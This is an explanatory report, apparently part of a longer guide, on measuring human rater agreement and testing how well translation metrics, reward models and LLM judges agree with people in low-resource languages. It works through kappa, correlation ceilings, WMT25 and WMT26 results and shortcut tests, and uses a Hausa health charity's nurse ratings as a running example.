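AfriMTE's raters each practised on 20 translations and then discussed their differences. Li and colleagues used the practice round as an entrance test, with 22 translations, two of them repeats. Candidates' scores for a repeated translation had to be within five points of each other. The researchers also checked for contradictions, such as a score of 100 on a translation with marked errors. They kept the two best candidates for each language, whose scores had to be within 20 points of each other on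 more than 80% of the test.

Raters can become careless after training, so researchers mix in control items. At WMT25, every rater scored the same set of translations, which can reveal unusually harsh or erratic raters. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the two answers in the opposite order, and raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. This rules out random clicking and a strong preference for the first answer. However, a rater can make the same mistake twice, which only a second rater is likely to expose.

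The WMT25 evaluation task covered 16 language pairs. In 14 of them, as Lavie and colleagues describe, every translation in the human evaluation received two ESA ratings. The other two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, used MQM. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most. This makes it easier to tell systems apart, but the rated texts are harder or more contested than those a typical user would send.

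Fomicheva and colleagues had three professional translators score each translation. If the highest and lowest scores were more than 30 points apart, they replaced the most divergent score with one from another translator. Given scores of 20, 35 and 75, for example, they would replace the 75. A second company also provided three ratings for each translation in the development and test sets. The researchers then adjusted each score for that rater's average and spread, so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally, and averaged the adjusted scores. The resulting test data covers Nepali, Sinhala, Pashto and Khmer, and *IndicQE-APE* (2026) still uses the Nepali and Sinhala ratings.

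Few teams can collect six ratings per item, but having two people rate a sample is enough. Li and colleagues did this for 300 of about 6,300 translations in each language. The charity's nurses have time for 300 ratings, so two of them both rate 100 answers and split another 100 between them. This shrinks the test set from 300 answers to 200 but lets the charity measure agreement.

### Calculating agreement with kappa

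Suppose the two nurses judge the 100 shared answers as follows (invented numbers):

| | Nurse B: safe | Nurse B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: safe | 70 | 10 |
| Nurse A: unsafe | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. But each nurse calls 80% of the answers safe, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

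Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.80. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the probability that both say "safe" plus the probability that both say "unsafe":

Pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each nurse had called half the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60. The nurses' lower kappa reflects a real problem, because nurse B would have sent half of the 20 answers that nurse A considered unsafe.

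A kappa value is more useful than its verbal label because papers label the same values differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) follows a common convention in which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", while Watts and colleagues call anything above 0.45 strong. For graded scales, weighted kappa treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters.

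Kappa is unreliable when almost all the labels are the same. If nurse A called all 100 answers safe and nurse B called 98 of them safe, they would agree 98% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 98%, so kappa would be 0. *I play of the cello* (2026) reports a similar case, in which annotators compared pairs of Japanese sentences and nearly always preferred the same kind. Very small samples also cause problems. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), two Swahili speakers reviewed six items and agreed on all of them, but kappa was undefined because the formula divided by zero. Publishing the full table of ratings alongside kappa avoids most of the confusion.

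### How disagreement caps a scorer's results

For scores from 0 to 100, correlation is the more natural measure, and it leads to a simple estimate of the best result a scorer could get. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality of an output plus a random error, and the two raters' errors are independent and equally large. If V is the variance of true quality and N the variance of the errors, the raters' correlation with each other is

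r = V / (V + N)

A perfect scorer would return the true quality with no error. Its correlation with one rater would be

V / √(V × (V + N)) = √(V / (V + N)) = √r

If two raters correlate at 0.5, a perfect scorer correlates with either of them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A scorer that correlates with each rater at 0.6 would agree with them more than they agree with each other.

Averaging several raters cancels some of the error and raises the ceiling. With k raters, r in the last formula becomes

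kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.82 with two raters, 0.87 with three and 0.93 with six. Each score in the MLQE-PE test sets is based on six raters.

Li and colleagues' two Hausa raters had a Pearson correlation of 0.406, so the ceiling on a metric's correlation with a single rater is 0.64. Their Twi raters reached 0.757, for a ceiling of 0.87. The Spearman correlation between raters was 0.476 in Hausa and 0.648 in Wolof, which gives ceilings of roughly 0.69 and 0.80. SSA-COMET's reference-free results were 0.428 in Hausa and 0.689 in Wolof, about 62% and 86% of those ceilings. Noisier ratings explain part of the gap between the two languages, but SSA-COMET also seems to be worse at judging Hausa. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for Pearson correlation and the researchers removed some suspicious ratings before testing.

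The ceiling is also uncertain when few answers are rated twice. With 100 such answers and a measured correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.34 to 0.63, which puts the ceiling between about 0.58 and 0.80.

Comparisons have a ceiling as well. Suppose two raters must each pick the better of two answers, and they agree on 80% of pairs. If all pairs are equally hard and each rater picks the truly better answer with probability p, then

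p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80

which gives p = 0.89, and a perfect scorer would match one rater 89% of the time. At the other extreme, 60% of the pairs might be obvious and the rest coin tosses. The raters would still agree on 80%, but no scorer could match one of them on more than 80%. A reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 78% might therefore be close to perfect or have plenty of room to improve, depending on the mix of pairs.

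All these calculations assume that raters make independent mistakes. If both nurses are too generous to fluent answers, they will agree more and the ceiling will look higher, but their ratings will be no more accurate. LLM judges may well share mistakes too. In *M-GATE* (2026), three LLM judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 among themselves, while three human raters reached 0.69 on the same number of items. The higher alpha is not evidence that the LLMs were right more often, and several LLMs that agree are a poor substitute for a second nurse.

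### When high agreement is misleading

Lavie and colleagues measured how well the second WMT25 rater's error spans matched the first's. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of the second rater's marked text that the first also marked) and recall (the share of the first rater's marked text that the second also marked). They gave half credit for characters that both raters marked but with different severity. The table gives the results for translations from English into four languages.

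| Target language | F1, all characters pooled | F1, averaged over segments |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 93.4 | 96.3 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 57.4 | 78.9 |
| Japanese | 12.0 | 64.3 |

Maasai has far less digital text than Japanese, but its raters agreed almost perfectly because the translations were so bad. Raters often marked a whole Maasai segment as wrong, frequently because the system had made up the text, and two people who both mark everything match on every character. Raters also marked many Egyptian Arabic segments as entirely wrong because systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead. The Japanese errors were mostly small, and two careful raters can easily mark different words.

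Pooling the characters exaggerates the effect. Suppose one rater marks four characters in a good translation and the other marks six, with two in common, so their F1 is 40%. If both raters also mark every character of a useless 100-character translation, the pooled F1 rises to 97%. Averaging over segments gives each segment equal weight, which is probably why the Japanese figure rises to 64.3, especially if segments that neither rater marked count as perfect matches.

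The Maasai figure shows that raters can recognise a useless translation, but it is weak evidence that they would agree on which of two passable translations is better. The charity could have the same problem if it tests a weak assistant whose answers are mostly nonsense. It needs to measure agreement on the kind of answers it would consider sending.

Discarding items that raters disagree on also inflates measured agreement. AfriMTE reports average correlations between raters of 0.797 for adequacy and 0.748 for fluency, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after removing translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points. Li and colleagues used the same adequacy guidelines without that filter, and their correlations ranged from 0.249 for Zulu to 0.757 for Twi. The texts and translation systems also differed, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Removing disputed items can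 be reasonable for training data, but in a test set it may remove the hardest cases and make the scorer look more accurate than it is. It is better to calculate agreement before removing any items and to report how many were dropped.

Li and colleagues excluded languages from the test set when raters agreed too little. Igbo, Zulu and Lingala fell below the agreement threshold, so the team used their ratings only for training. This keeps unreliable ratings out of the test set, but it leaves speakers of those three languages without test results.

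### Agreement on answers and on translations

PARIKSHA offers the broadest evidence on open-ended answers. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Three people judged each item. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.54 when they chose between two answers, with ties allowed, and 0.49 when they rated single answers. In the comparisons, kappa was lower on cultural questions (0.50) than on the others (0.57). The higher figure is encouraging for a health assistant, though it also covers finance questions.

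For translation, *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) is the closest match to the charity's case. Three raters scored translated health and technology documents in five African languages. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on only 30 documents per language, was 0.57 for Hausa, 0.40 for Swahili, 0.81 for Yorùbá and 0.54 for Zulu. Zulu had the weakest agreement in Li and colleagues' data but not here, so a team can't look up a fixed level of agreement for a language.

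These figures are not strictly comparable, because ordinary kappa counts every difference as a full disagreement, while measures for numerical scores treat 70 and 75 as nearly the same. Still, raters seem to agree nearly as much on answers as on translations, even though many different answers can be good.

The question raters are asked may matter more. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators judged narrower points, such as whether an answer was a refusal or whether it was harmful. Kappa was at least 0.66 for every model and question in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and no lower overall than in English. The evaluators agreed perfectly on refusals, which are easy to recognise.

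Agreement on overall preference can be much lower. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) had two of its authors compare mathematical explanations in Swahili from two models, and they agreed on only 41% of 54 items. One chose "tie" 51% of the time and the other never did, so they could have agreed on at most 49% of items. When both picked a winner, they must have picked the same one more than four times in five. Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie, which a short discussion beforehand might have fixed. *TaP* (2025) used the same three options on data in Chinese, a better-resourced language, and found human agreement of nearly 80%.

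This is a reason for the charity to ask "Is this medically safe to send?" rather than which answer is better, and to agree on what "safe" means before the nurses start rating.

### Working without raters

Some teams use scorers in languages where they have no human ratings for the task. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four LLM judges in English and several low-resource languages. Its only human ratings outside English were for translation. With one way of prompting, the judges' average score on question answering was 0.245 higher in English than in the low-resource languages. With another, it was 0.258 lower in English. Without human ratings of those answers, nobody can tell which result is closer to the truth.

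For WMT26, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built an LLM judge to find error-free translations into Northern Sámi and other languages. Neither of them speaks Northern Sámi, and they had no rated translations for development. They took 2,000 segments from the translation task's data and assumed 1,000 were correct. They damaged the other 1,000 by adding punctuation errors, deleting words, and inserting random Sámi words or pieces of the English source.

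Garland and Berger describe the result as "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset". Some of the supposedly correct translations may be wrong, and a Northern Sámi speaker could have checked a few dozen of them in an afternoon. The artificial errors are also cruder than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, so a judge could catch all of them and still miss the mistakes that matter. When commercial models beat a Norwegian-developed model on this data, Garland and Berger could not tell whether the commercial models were really better at Northern Sámi, the prompt suited them, or the artificial errors had skewed the test.

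## Measuring how well a scorer agrees with people in each language

The charity now has nurses' ratings for about 200 Hausa answers and three scorers to compare: an English-trained reward model, a multilingual judge and a general-purpose LLM. It could measure each scorer's agreement with the nurses in several ways, and the same scorer won't always come out best. The right measure depends on what the charity wants to use the scorer for.

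### Matching the measure to the job

A team that wants to choose between assistants needs system-level agreement. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy on the systems' average scores. WMT25 used a refinement, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also considers how certain the order is. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value pₕ, and the same test on the scorer's output gives pₘ. The pair then earns

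credit = 1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

and SPA is the average over all pairs. If people clearly prefer one assistant (pₕ = 0.02) and the scorer barely separates the two (pₘ = 0.45), the pair earns 0.57 instead of full marks. Guessing gives about 0.5.

WMT25 had around 20 translation systems for each language pair, or about 190 pairs of systems. The charity is considering three assistants, which make only three pairs, and a scorer that ranked the assistants at random would get all three pairs right one time in six. So the charity can't measure system-level agreement in Hausa, and would do better to choose the assistant directly from the nurses' ratings.

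Even when a scorer ranks systems well, a small difference between their scores may not be reliable. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. For GPT-4.1, which scored translations from 0 to 100, the required gap was 6.1 points. That figure pools 14 language pairs and applies to translations, but it is a reason to be cautious about a three-point lead from an LLM judge.

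Picking the best of several answers to one question is a segment-level task. The scorer only has to rank those answers correctly, and pairwise accuracy measures that. Holding back bad answers is harder, because a single cut-off has to work for every question. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) suits this task. It is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. If the nurses called 160 answers safe and 40 unsafe, there are 6,400 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, and a scorer that ordered 5,120 of them correctly would have an AUC of 0.80. Garland and Berger used ROC analysis to choose the prompt and model for their WMT26 judge, whose tasks included identifying error-free translations.

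### Why pairs should come from the same question

Suppose a nurse and a reward model score two answers to each of two questions (invented numbers):

| Question | Answer | Nurse | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should I wash my hands? | A | 90 | 1 |
| How should I wash my hands? | B | 80 | 2 |
| How do I treat malaria? | C | 40 | −2 |
| How do I treat malaria? | D | 30 | −1 |

Over the four answers, the Pearson correlation is 0.87, and the reward model orders four of the six possible pairs correctly. But it gets the two pairs that matter wrong, preferring B to A and D to C. Its scores correctly reflect only that the assistant handles handwashing better than malaria.

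Lavie and colleagues included a scorer designed to expose this problem. Its only input is the source text, so it can predict that a hard text will be translated badly, but it can't distinguish a good translation of that text from a bad one. WMT25 compared translations only with others of the same source, and the source-only scorer's segment-level accuracy in those comparisons was just 0.193.

Pooling answers to different questions can also make a reward model look worse than it is. Its scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each question, which can put answers to different questions in the wrong order even if the model ranks the answers to each question perfectly. These constants don't affect comparisons between answers to the same question, so high pairwise accuracy on those comparisons doesn't show that one cut-off will suit every question.

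### Ties

People often give two outputs the same score. WMT25's segment-level measure gives credit for recognising this:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order for both + pairs tied for both) / all pairs

If the nurses judge three pairs out of ten to be ties, a reward model that returns scores like 1.4127 and 1.4126 will almost never produce a tie, so it can usually get at most seven right. WMT25 used tie calibration, which treats any difference below a threshold as a tie and picks the threshold that maximizes each scorer's accuracy. This makes every scorer look slightly better than it would on new data, because the best threshold for new data isn't known in advance.

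Calibration can add ties but can't break them, which probably hurt the LLM judges. Their prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and described only four points on that scale, so a judge might give many translations the same score. Claude 4 had the highest system-level score for English–Czech, 0.880, but a segment-level accuracy of only 0.281. Raters tied on about 12% of those translation pairs, so a scorer that chose the better translation at random and never tied would have reached about 0.44. A judge that ranks systems so well is unlikely to rank translations worse than chance, so frequent ties are a more likely explanation.

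The charity can reduce ties by having its LLM judge score each answer several times and averaging the scores. In *Hy-MT3*, the standard deviation of the team's LLM judge over ten runs was 3.31 points on average, enough to separate many answers that would tie on a single run. Ten human annotators varied by 15.57 points on the same translations. The judge's consistency is convenient, but its scores can still reflect the same mistake in every run.

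### Results from WMT25

The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level figures are SPA, and the segment-level figures are accuracy with tie calibration.

| Scorer | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
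| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Translation-only scorer | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only scorer | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best scorer for ranking systems, but chrF was better at ranking individual translations. chrF is a simple formula from 2015 that counts the short runs of characters a translation shares with a human reference. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of such metrics surprising and don't fully explain it. They note that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and that the languages were more varied.

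The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4.1, which was given no reference and probably lost credit because of ties. GEMBA-v2 did better at segment level with a smaller model from the same family, so the way a team prompts a judge and extracts its scores seems to matter a lot. chrF depends on the quality of its references, and good translators can be hard to find for a low-resource language. Its average system-level score was 0.152 lower in three language pairs where the human references ranked poorly than in those where they ranked first. The charity can't use chrF anyway, because two good answers to a health question may share very little wording.

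The result for the translation-only scorer is more worrying. It beat CometKiwi at both levels and GPT-4.1 at segment level without access to the source. A scorer can therefore reach about 0.49 without checking the meaning, so agreement at that level is little evidence that it would detect an error in meaning, such as the wrong amount of salt.

Averages also hide large differences between languages. The Maasai figures for GPT-4.1 in the next table are derived from the averages that Lavie and colleagues give for Italian and Maasai together. There is no chrF result for Maasai because it had no reference translations.

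| From English into | GPT-4.1, system | CometKiwi, system | GPT-4.1, segment | chrF, segment | CometKiwi, segment | Source-only, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.929 | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.730 | 0.651 | 0.131 |
| Estonian | 0.840 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.542 | 0.136 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.777 | 0.473 | 0.563 | 0.665 | 0.468 | 0.141 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.868 | 0.140 | 0.531 | 0.625 | 0.369 | 0.370 |
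| Maasai | 0.61 | 0.422 | 0.54 | – | 0.489 | 0.493 |

The source-only scorer in the last column is a useful baseline. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it ties on every pair and is right only when the raters also tied. In Maasai, they seem to have tied on about half the pairs, which makes sense given how many of the translations were useless. CometKiwi's 0.489 in Maasai is therefore no better than calling every pair a tie, even though it is higher than its 0.468 for Bhojpuri. Many other scorers got the same 0.489 in Maasai, or 0.369 to 0.370 in Egyptian Arabic, presumably by calling all or nearly all pairs ties.

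CometKiwi ranked the systems almost backwards in Egyptian Arabic, with a system-level score of 0.140 against the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 reached 0.868 on the same systems, and CometKiwi reached 0.761 in Icelandic, so a user could not have foreseen this failure from the test or from CometKiwi's average score.

Segment-level accuracy is a poor way to compare languages. GPT-4.1 scored higher in Bhojpuri (0.563) than in Czech (0.469), although Czech has far more digital text. The Bhojpuri translations probably differed more in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Comparing several scorers on the same Bhojpuri translations is much safer.

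### Results in African languages

WMT25 also ran its scorers on a challenge set that Li and colleagues built from translations by six systems. The set has 12,768 human adequacy ratings in 11 language pairs that combine African languages with English, French or Portuguese. Most scorers had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with the ratings, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa the correlations fell to about 0.1. As in the main test, chrF was competitive, doing about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric submitted.

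Li and colleagues reported averages of around 0.6 in their own paper, where the LLM judges were given five rated translations from each language pair and the best of the trained metrics used African-language ratings as training data. The two sets of tests may cover different translations, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that scorers do much better with even a few examples in the right language.

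Prompts also affect how well a judge agrees with people. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested four LLM judges on ratings from the same African collection, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46. One prompting strategy produced both extremes, 0.455 with Gemma and 0.219 with Aya. Asking the judge to play a role raised Aya's correlation to 0.404 and lowered Gemma's to 0.423. A prompt that worked well with another judge may therefore be a bad choice for the charity's.

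String-overlap metrics may agree poorly with human ratings even when references are available, despite the success of chrF. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), METEOR, a metric based mainly on matching words, had a correlation of only 0.12 with human adequacy ratings on 50 English–Wolof translations. The paper attributes this to Wolof's flexible syntax, which allows several correct versions of a sentence. But the translations averaged 4.59 out of 5, which left few differences in quality to rank, and with 50 items the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.39. The result doesn't support using METEOR, though the test is too small to rule it out.

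Evaluations should also compare a scorer's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other in most language pairs without English. Those pairs mostly involve low-resource languages, and the annotators' agreement was low, which made it easier for the models to exceed.

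### What changed at WMT26

The WMT26 findings appeared at the end of October 2026. In the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces from them, LLM judges lead at both levels:

| Scorer | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |

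The segment-level figures now use newer judges and a new measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced this measure. For each pair of translations of the same source, it calculates the difference between their human scores and the difference between the scorer's scores, then correlates these differences across the whole test. A pair that people scored 90 and 20 counts for much more than a pair they scored 71 and 70. Judges that give round numbers lose little under this measure, because they mostly tie on pairs that people scored similarly. Some of the LLMs' improvement over chrF may therefore come from the new measure.

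The human data also changed in WMT26, which switched to contrastive ESA and used references that were machine translations people had corrected or software had selected. The WMT26 figures can't be compared directly with those from WMT25. Within WMT26, a recent LLM without a reference judged individual translations better than chrF did with one, while the older Llama-based judge still did worse than chrF.

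It is uncertain how much of this applies to low-resource languages. WMT covered 21 language pairs, including English into Kazakh, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, but of these four, only Northern Sámi is among the eight pairs in the averages. Gemini's segment-level average of 0.736 could come from scores of 0.80 on the other seven pairs and 0.29 on Northern Sámi. Garland and Berger couldn't tell whether newer models judge such languages better. They entered one version that used GPT-5.4 throughout and another that switched to GPT-5.6 Terra for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, but an average over eight pairs can't show whether the switch improved judgments in those three languages.

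The conference programme, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If that is true for Hausa, the charity could run a judge on its own computers and keep parents' questions private.

### Tests of reward models and judges

Reward models have no yearly contest like WMT. Developers mostly test them on fixed sets of items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and measure pairwise accuracy. These benchmarks avoid two of the problems above because they have no ties and only compare answers to the same prompt.

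The best-known multilingual set is M-RewardBench, which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues published in 2024. It has about 2,900 pairs in each of 23 languages and covers chat, safety, reasoning and translation. Most of it is a machine translation of the English RewardBench. Reward models did clearly worse in other languages than in English, and often preferred a different answer when the language changed. They also did better in higher-resource languages such as Spanish than in lower-resource ones such as Indonesian, but all 23 languages have a substantial amount of digital text, and none is African.

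M-RewardBench can show that a reward model loses accuracy outside English, and a poor result in Arabic or Hindi is a good reason to reject the model. But a model that does well in all 23 of the benchmark's languages could still fail in Hausa, which isn't one of them. CometKiwi's results in Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic show how much the same scorer's agreement with people can differ between two languages.

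MM-Eval, which Son, Yoon and colleagues released in 2024, relies much less on translation. Its main part covers 18 languages and includes tests made for particular languages, and another part covers well over a hundred. Its most useful finding for the charity is that LLM judges tended to give middling scores in low-resource languages, so good answers scored too low and bad ones too high. Such a judge may still rank two answers correctly, in which case pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem, but a cut-off meant to stop bad answers would let more of them through.

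In 2025, Fu and Liu tested whether five models gave the same verdict when judging the same item in different languages, using five tasks and 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa between a model's verdicts in different languages was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Larger models and models with multilingual training weren't reliably more consistent. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

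If a judge prefers one answer in the original language and the other in translation, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, provided the translation kept the meaning. The charity can check for such reversals before its nurses rate anything, by having a Hausa speaker translate 50 pairs of answers into English and running the judge on both versions. Frequent reversals would be a warning sign, but a low number would be less informative, because a judge that is wrong about rehydration could make the same mistake in both languages.

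### What translated tests miss

A translated benchmark keeps the English labels for which answer is better, even if translation has changed the answers. Suppose one of two English recipes is worse because it swaps the amounts of sugar and salt, and the translation system garbles both so badly that a Hausa speaker cannot tell which is better. The benchmark still labels the same recipe as worse.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a reward model's true accuracy is a, and translation turns a share e of the pairs into coin tosses, its measured accuracy is

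(1 − e) × a + e × 0.5

If a scorer's true accuracy were 90%, but a fifth of the pairs were spoiled and it got only half of those right, the benchmark would report 82%. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues found that reward models scored higher on better translations.

The same formula can show when translation errors are unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy. On Hong and colleagues' translation of RewardBench, ArmoRM was about 21 points less accurate in Chinese than in English. To explain the whole drop, translation would have had to spoil about half of the pairs or reverse the right answer in about a quarter. Machine translation into Chinese isn't that bad, so most of the loss probably came from the reward model. The cause of a similar drop would be harder to identify in Hausa, where machine translation is worse.

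Translated test sets can also favour scorers trained on a lot of translated text. A team choosing between Pombal and colleagues' judges by M-RewardBench alone would have picked the one trained on translated examples, which did worse on every other test.

Even a perfect translation of an English test leaves out choices that people in another country would care about. The test might pair a good answer that tells a parent to phone the family doctor with a bad one that suggests waiting a week. It is unlikely to cover questions on which nurses in northern Nigeria would have firm views, such as whether a parent in rural Kano should go to the nearest health post or travel to a hospital, or how to store a rehydration drink without a fridge.

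CARB, a 2025 benchmark, tests reward models on this kind of cultural knowledge across ten cultures. The models had clear weaknesses, and their scores depended largely on surface features of an answer rather than an understanding of the culture. For example, a reward model might favour an answer because it mentions Nigeria, whether or not the advice suits Nigerian parents. The charity can't learn enough about its own users from ten cultures, but its nurses can write similar pairs in an afternoon.

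### How much 200 pairs can show

Three answers to each of 67 questions make about 200 answers and about 200 same-question pairs. Suppose the English-trained reward model agrees with the nurses on 70% of them. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points either way. The reward model's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 64% and 76%, which is clearly better than guessing and clearly short of reliable. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 900 pairs.

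The real margin is probably wider, because the three pairs from each question share answers. If the reward model fails to detect a mistake in one answer, it can misjudge two pairs. To allow for this, the charity can draw 67 questions at random from its 67, with repeats, and recalculate the accuracy. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results give a more realistic interval.

The general-purpose LLM agrees with the nurses on 75% of the pairs. Both scorers saw the same pairs, so the comparison depends only on those where one was right and the other wrong:

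| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | 125 | 15 |
| Reward model wrong | 25 | 35 |

The LLM won 25 of these 40 pairs and the reward model won 15. The LLM's lead is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the reward model could still be better. The charity could reasonably prefer the LLM for now, but it shouldn't discard the reward model on this evidence, especially if it is much cheaper to run.

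Accuracy estimates are even less precise for smaller groups of pairs. If 30 of the 200 pairs involve the dose of a medicine and the reward model gets 21 of them right, its accuracy is again 70%, but the margin of error is about 16 points. Answers about doses are the most likely to harm a child, so the nurses should next rate answers to more questions about doses.

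## Testing for fluent answers with the wrong content

The charity's reward model agreed with the nurses on 70% of pairs, but it could have done so largely by preferring well-written Hausa. Bad answers are often badly written, so a scorer that judged only the writing would agree with the nurses much of the time. It would also accept the recipe with six spoonfuls of salt. To find out what the reward model responds to, the charity needs test answers that are well written but wrong.

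### How a scorer can skip the comparison

Suppose raters score each translation by adding its adequacy and its fluency, which vary equally and have a correlation of ρ with each other. A scorer that measured fluency perfectly and ignored adequacy would have this correlation with the raters' scores:

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The scorer's correlation with the raters would be 0.71 if adequacy and fluency were unrelated, and 0.87 if ρ were 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, the scorer would still reach 0.5 even if the raters cared only about adequacy. No real scorer measures fluency perfectly, but the correlations of about 0.4 that Li and colleagues reported in Hausa are below all three figures.

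A scorer can also predict quality from the source alone, because hard sources usually get worse translations. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) compared scorers that read only the source with COMET, which also reads the translation and a reference. Kendall's τ between the source-only scores and COMET's was 0.30 to 0.46, so they ordered roughly 65% to 73% of pairs the same way. The paper suggests that COMET may have learned to associate long sources with low quality, since a longer text gives a translator more chances to make mistakes. Overlapping training data could also explain some of the agreement.

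These shortcuts matter more now that translation systems usually produce fluent text. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's team found accuracy errors in 56.0% of 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, and omissions or additions in 21.2%. The team notes that fluency rarely reveals such errors.

### Hiding or swapping the source

*Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) argued that the success of the best QE systems was overestimated. An ensemble of pre-trained multilingual models had dominated the WMT contest in 2019. In partial-input tests, where QE models received only the source or only the translation, they still did very well on the standard datasets, although neither text alone can show whether a translation is faithful.

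Sun and colleagues suspected that QE models were not capturing adequacy at all, and they blamed the data. Most of the translations were good, so a model saw few bad ones to learn from and was penalized little for missing them. Certain words also tended to appear in sentences with high or low scores, and a model could learn those associations without comparing the translation with its source.

A partial-input test shows that a dataset allows a shortcut, but a model that sees both texts might still compare them. To test a finished scorer, researchers can give it the wrong source and see whether its scores change. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) did this by shuffling the sources among the translations. COMET's scores barely changed, and their correlation with the original scores never fell below 0.979. For MetricX, the correlation fell as low as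 0.42. COMET also used a reference translation, so the result doesn't show that CometKiwi, which has none, would ignore the source too.

Another approach is to write items whose correct translation can be identified only from the source. *ACES* (2022), a collection of challenge sets for translation metrics, does this in some items by making the reference ambiguous. Several metrics seemed to ignore the source. Most of those strongly favored one kind of translation rather than choosing at random, a preference that would look like skill on a test where that kind was usually right.

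### What the translation-only baseline shows

The translation-only scorer at WMT25 is also a partial-input test. Lavie and colleagues use it to identify tests that are too easy or reward irrelevant cues. The scorer got 0.494 at segment level, slightly higher than CometKiwi's 0.484.

Raters tied on about 19% of pairs, judging by the score of the source-only baseline, which ties on every pair. A scorer that guessed at random and never tied would therefore get about 40% right. The translation-only scorer beat that by 9 points, and GEMBA-v2, the best official reference-free entry at segment level, beat it by 13. So the translation-only scorer, which had no access to the source, achieved about 70% of GEMBA-v2's advantage over guessing.

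But this does not show that CometKiwi makes no use of the source. The two scorers use different encoders, and the translation-only scorer was trained on WMT data up to 2022, while most of CometKiwi's training data came from 2017 to 2019. CometKiwi also has to fit both texts into one limited sequence, which may have hurt it on WMT25's long paragraphs. It could be detecting some errors of meaning but losing that advantage because of these other differences.

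The translation-only scorer did even better when Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems likely to have trained on metric scores, so such training was not the only reason it did well. Its system-level score rose from 0.572 to 0.684, while CometKiwi's rose only from 0.526 to 0.551. GPT-4.1 scored 0.840 on the remaining systems, a lead that would be hard to explain by fluency alone.

The measure of agreement also affects how strong the baseline looks. When DiIanni and Deutsch ranked scorers from an earlier round by four segment-level measures, a translation-only scorer placed between 6th and 16th, depending on the measure. The WMT26 results in *Hy-MT3* don't include a translation-only scorer, so they don't show how much of the newer judges' accuracy one could match.

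### Edits that change the meaning

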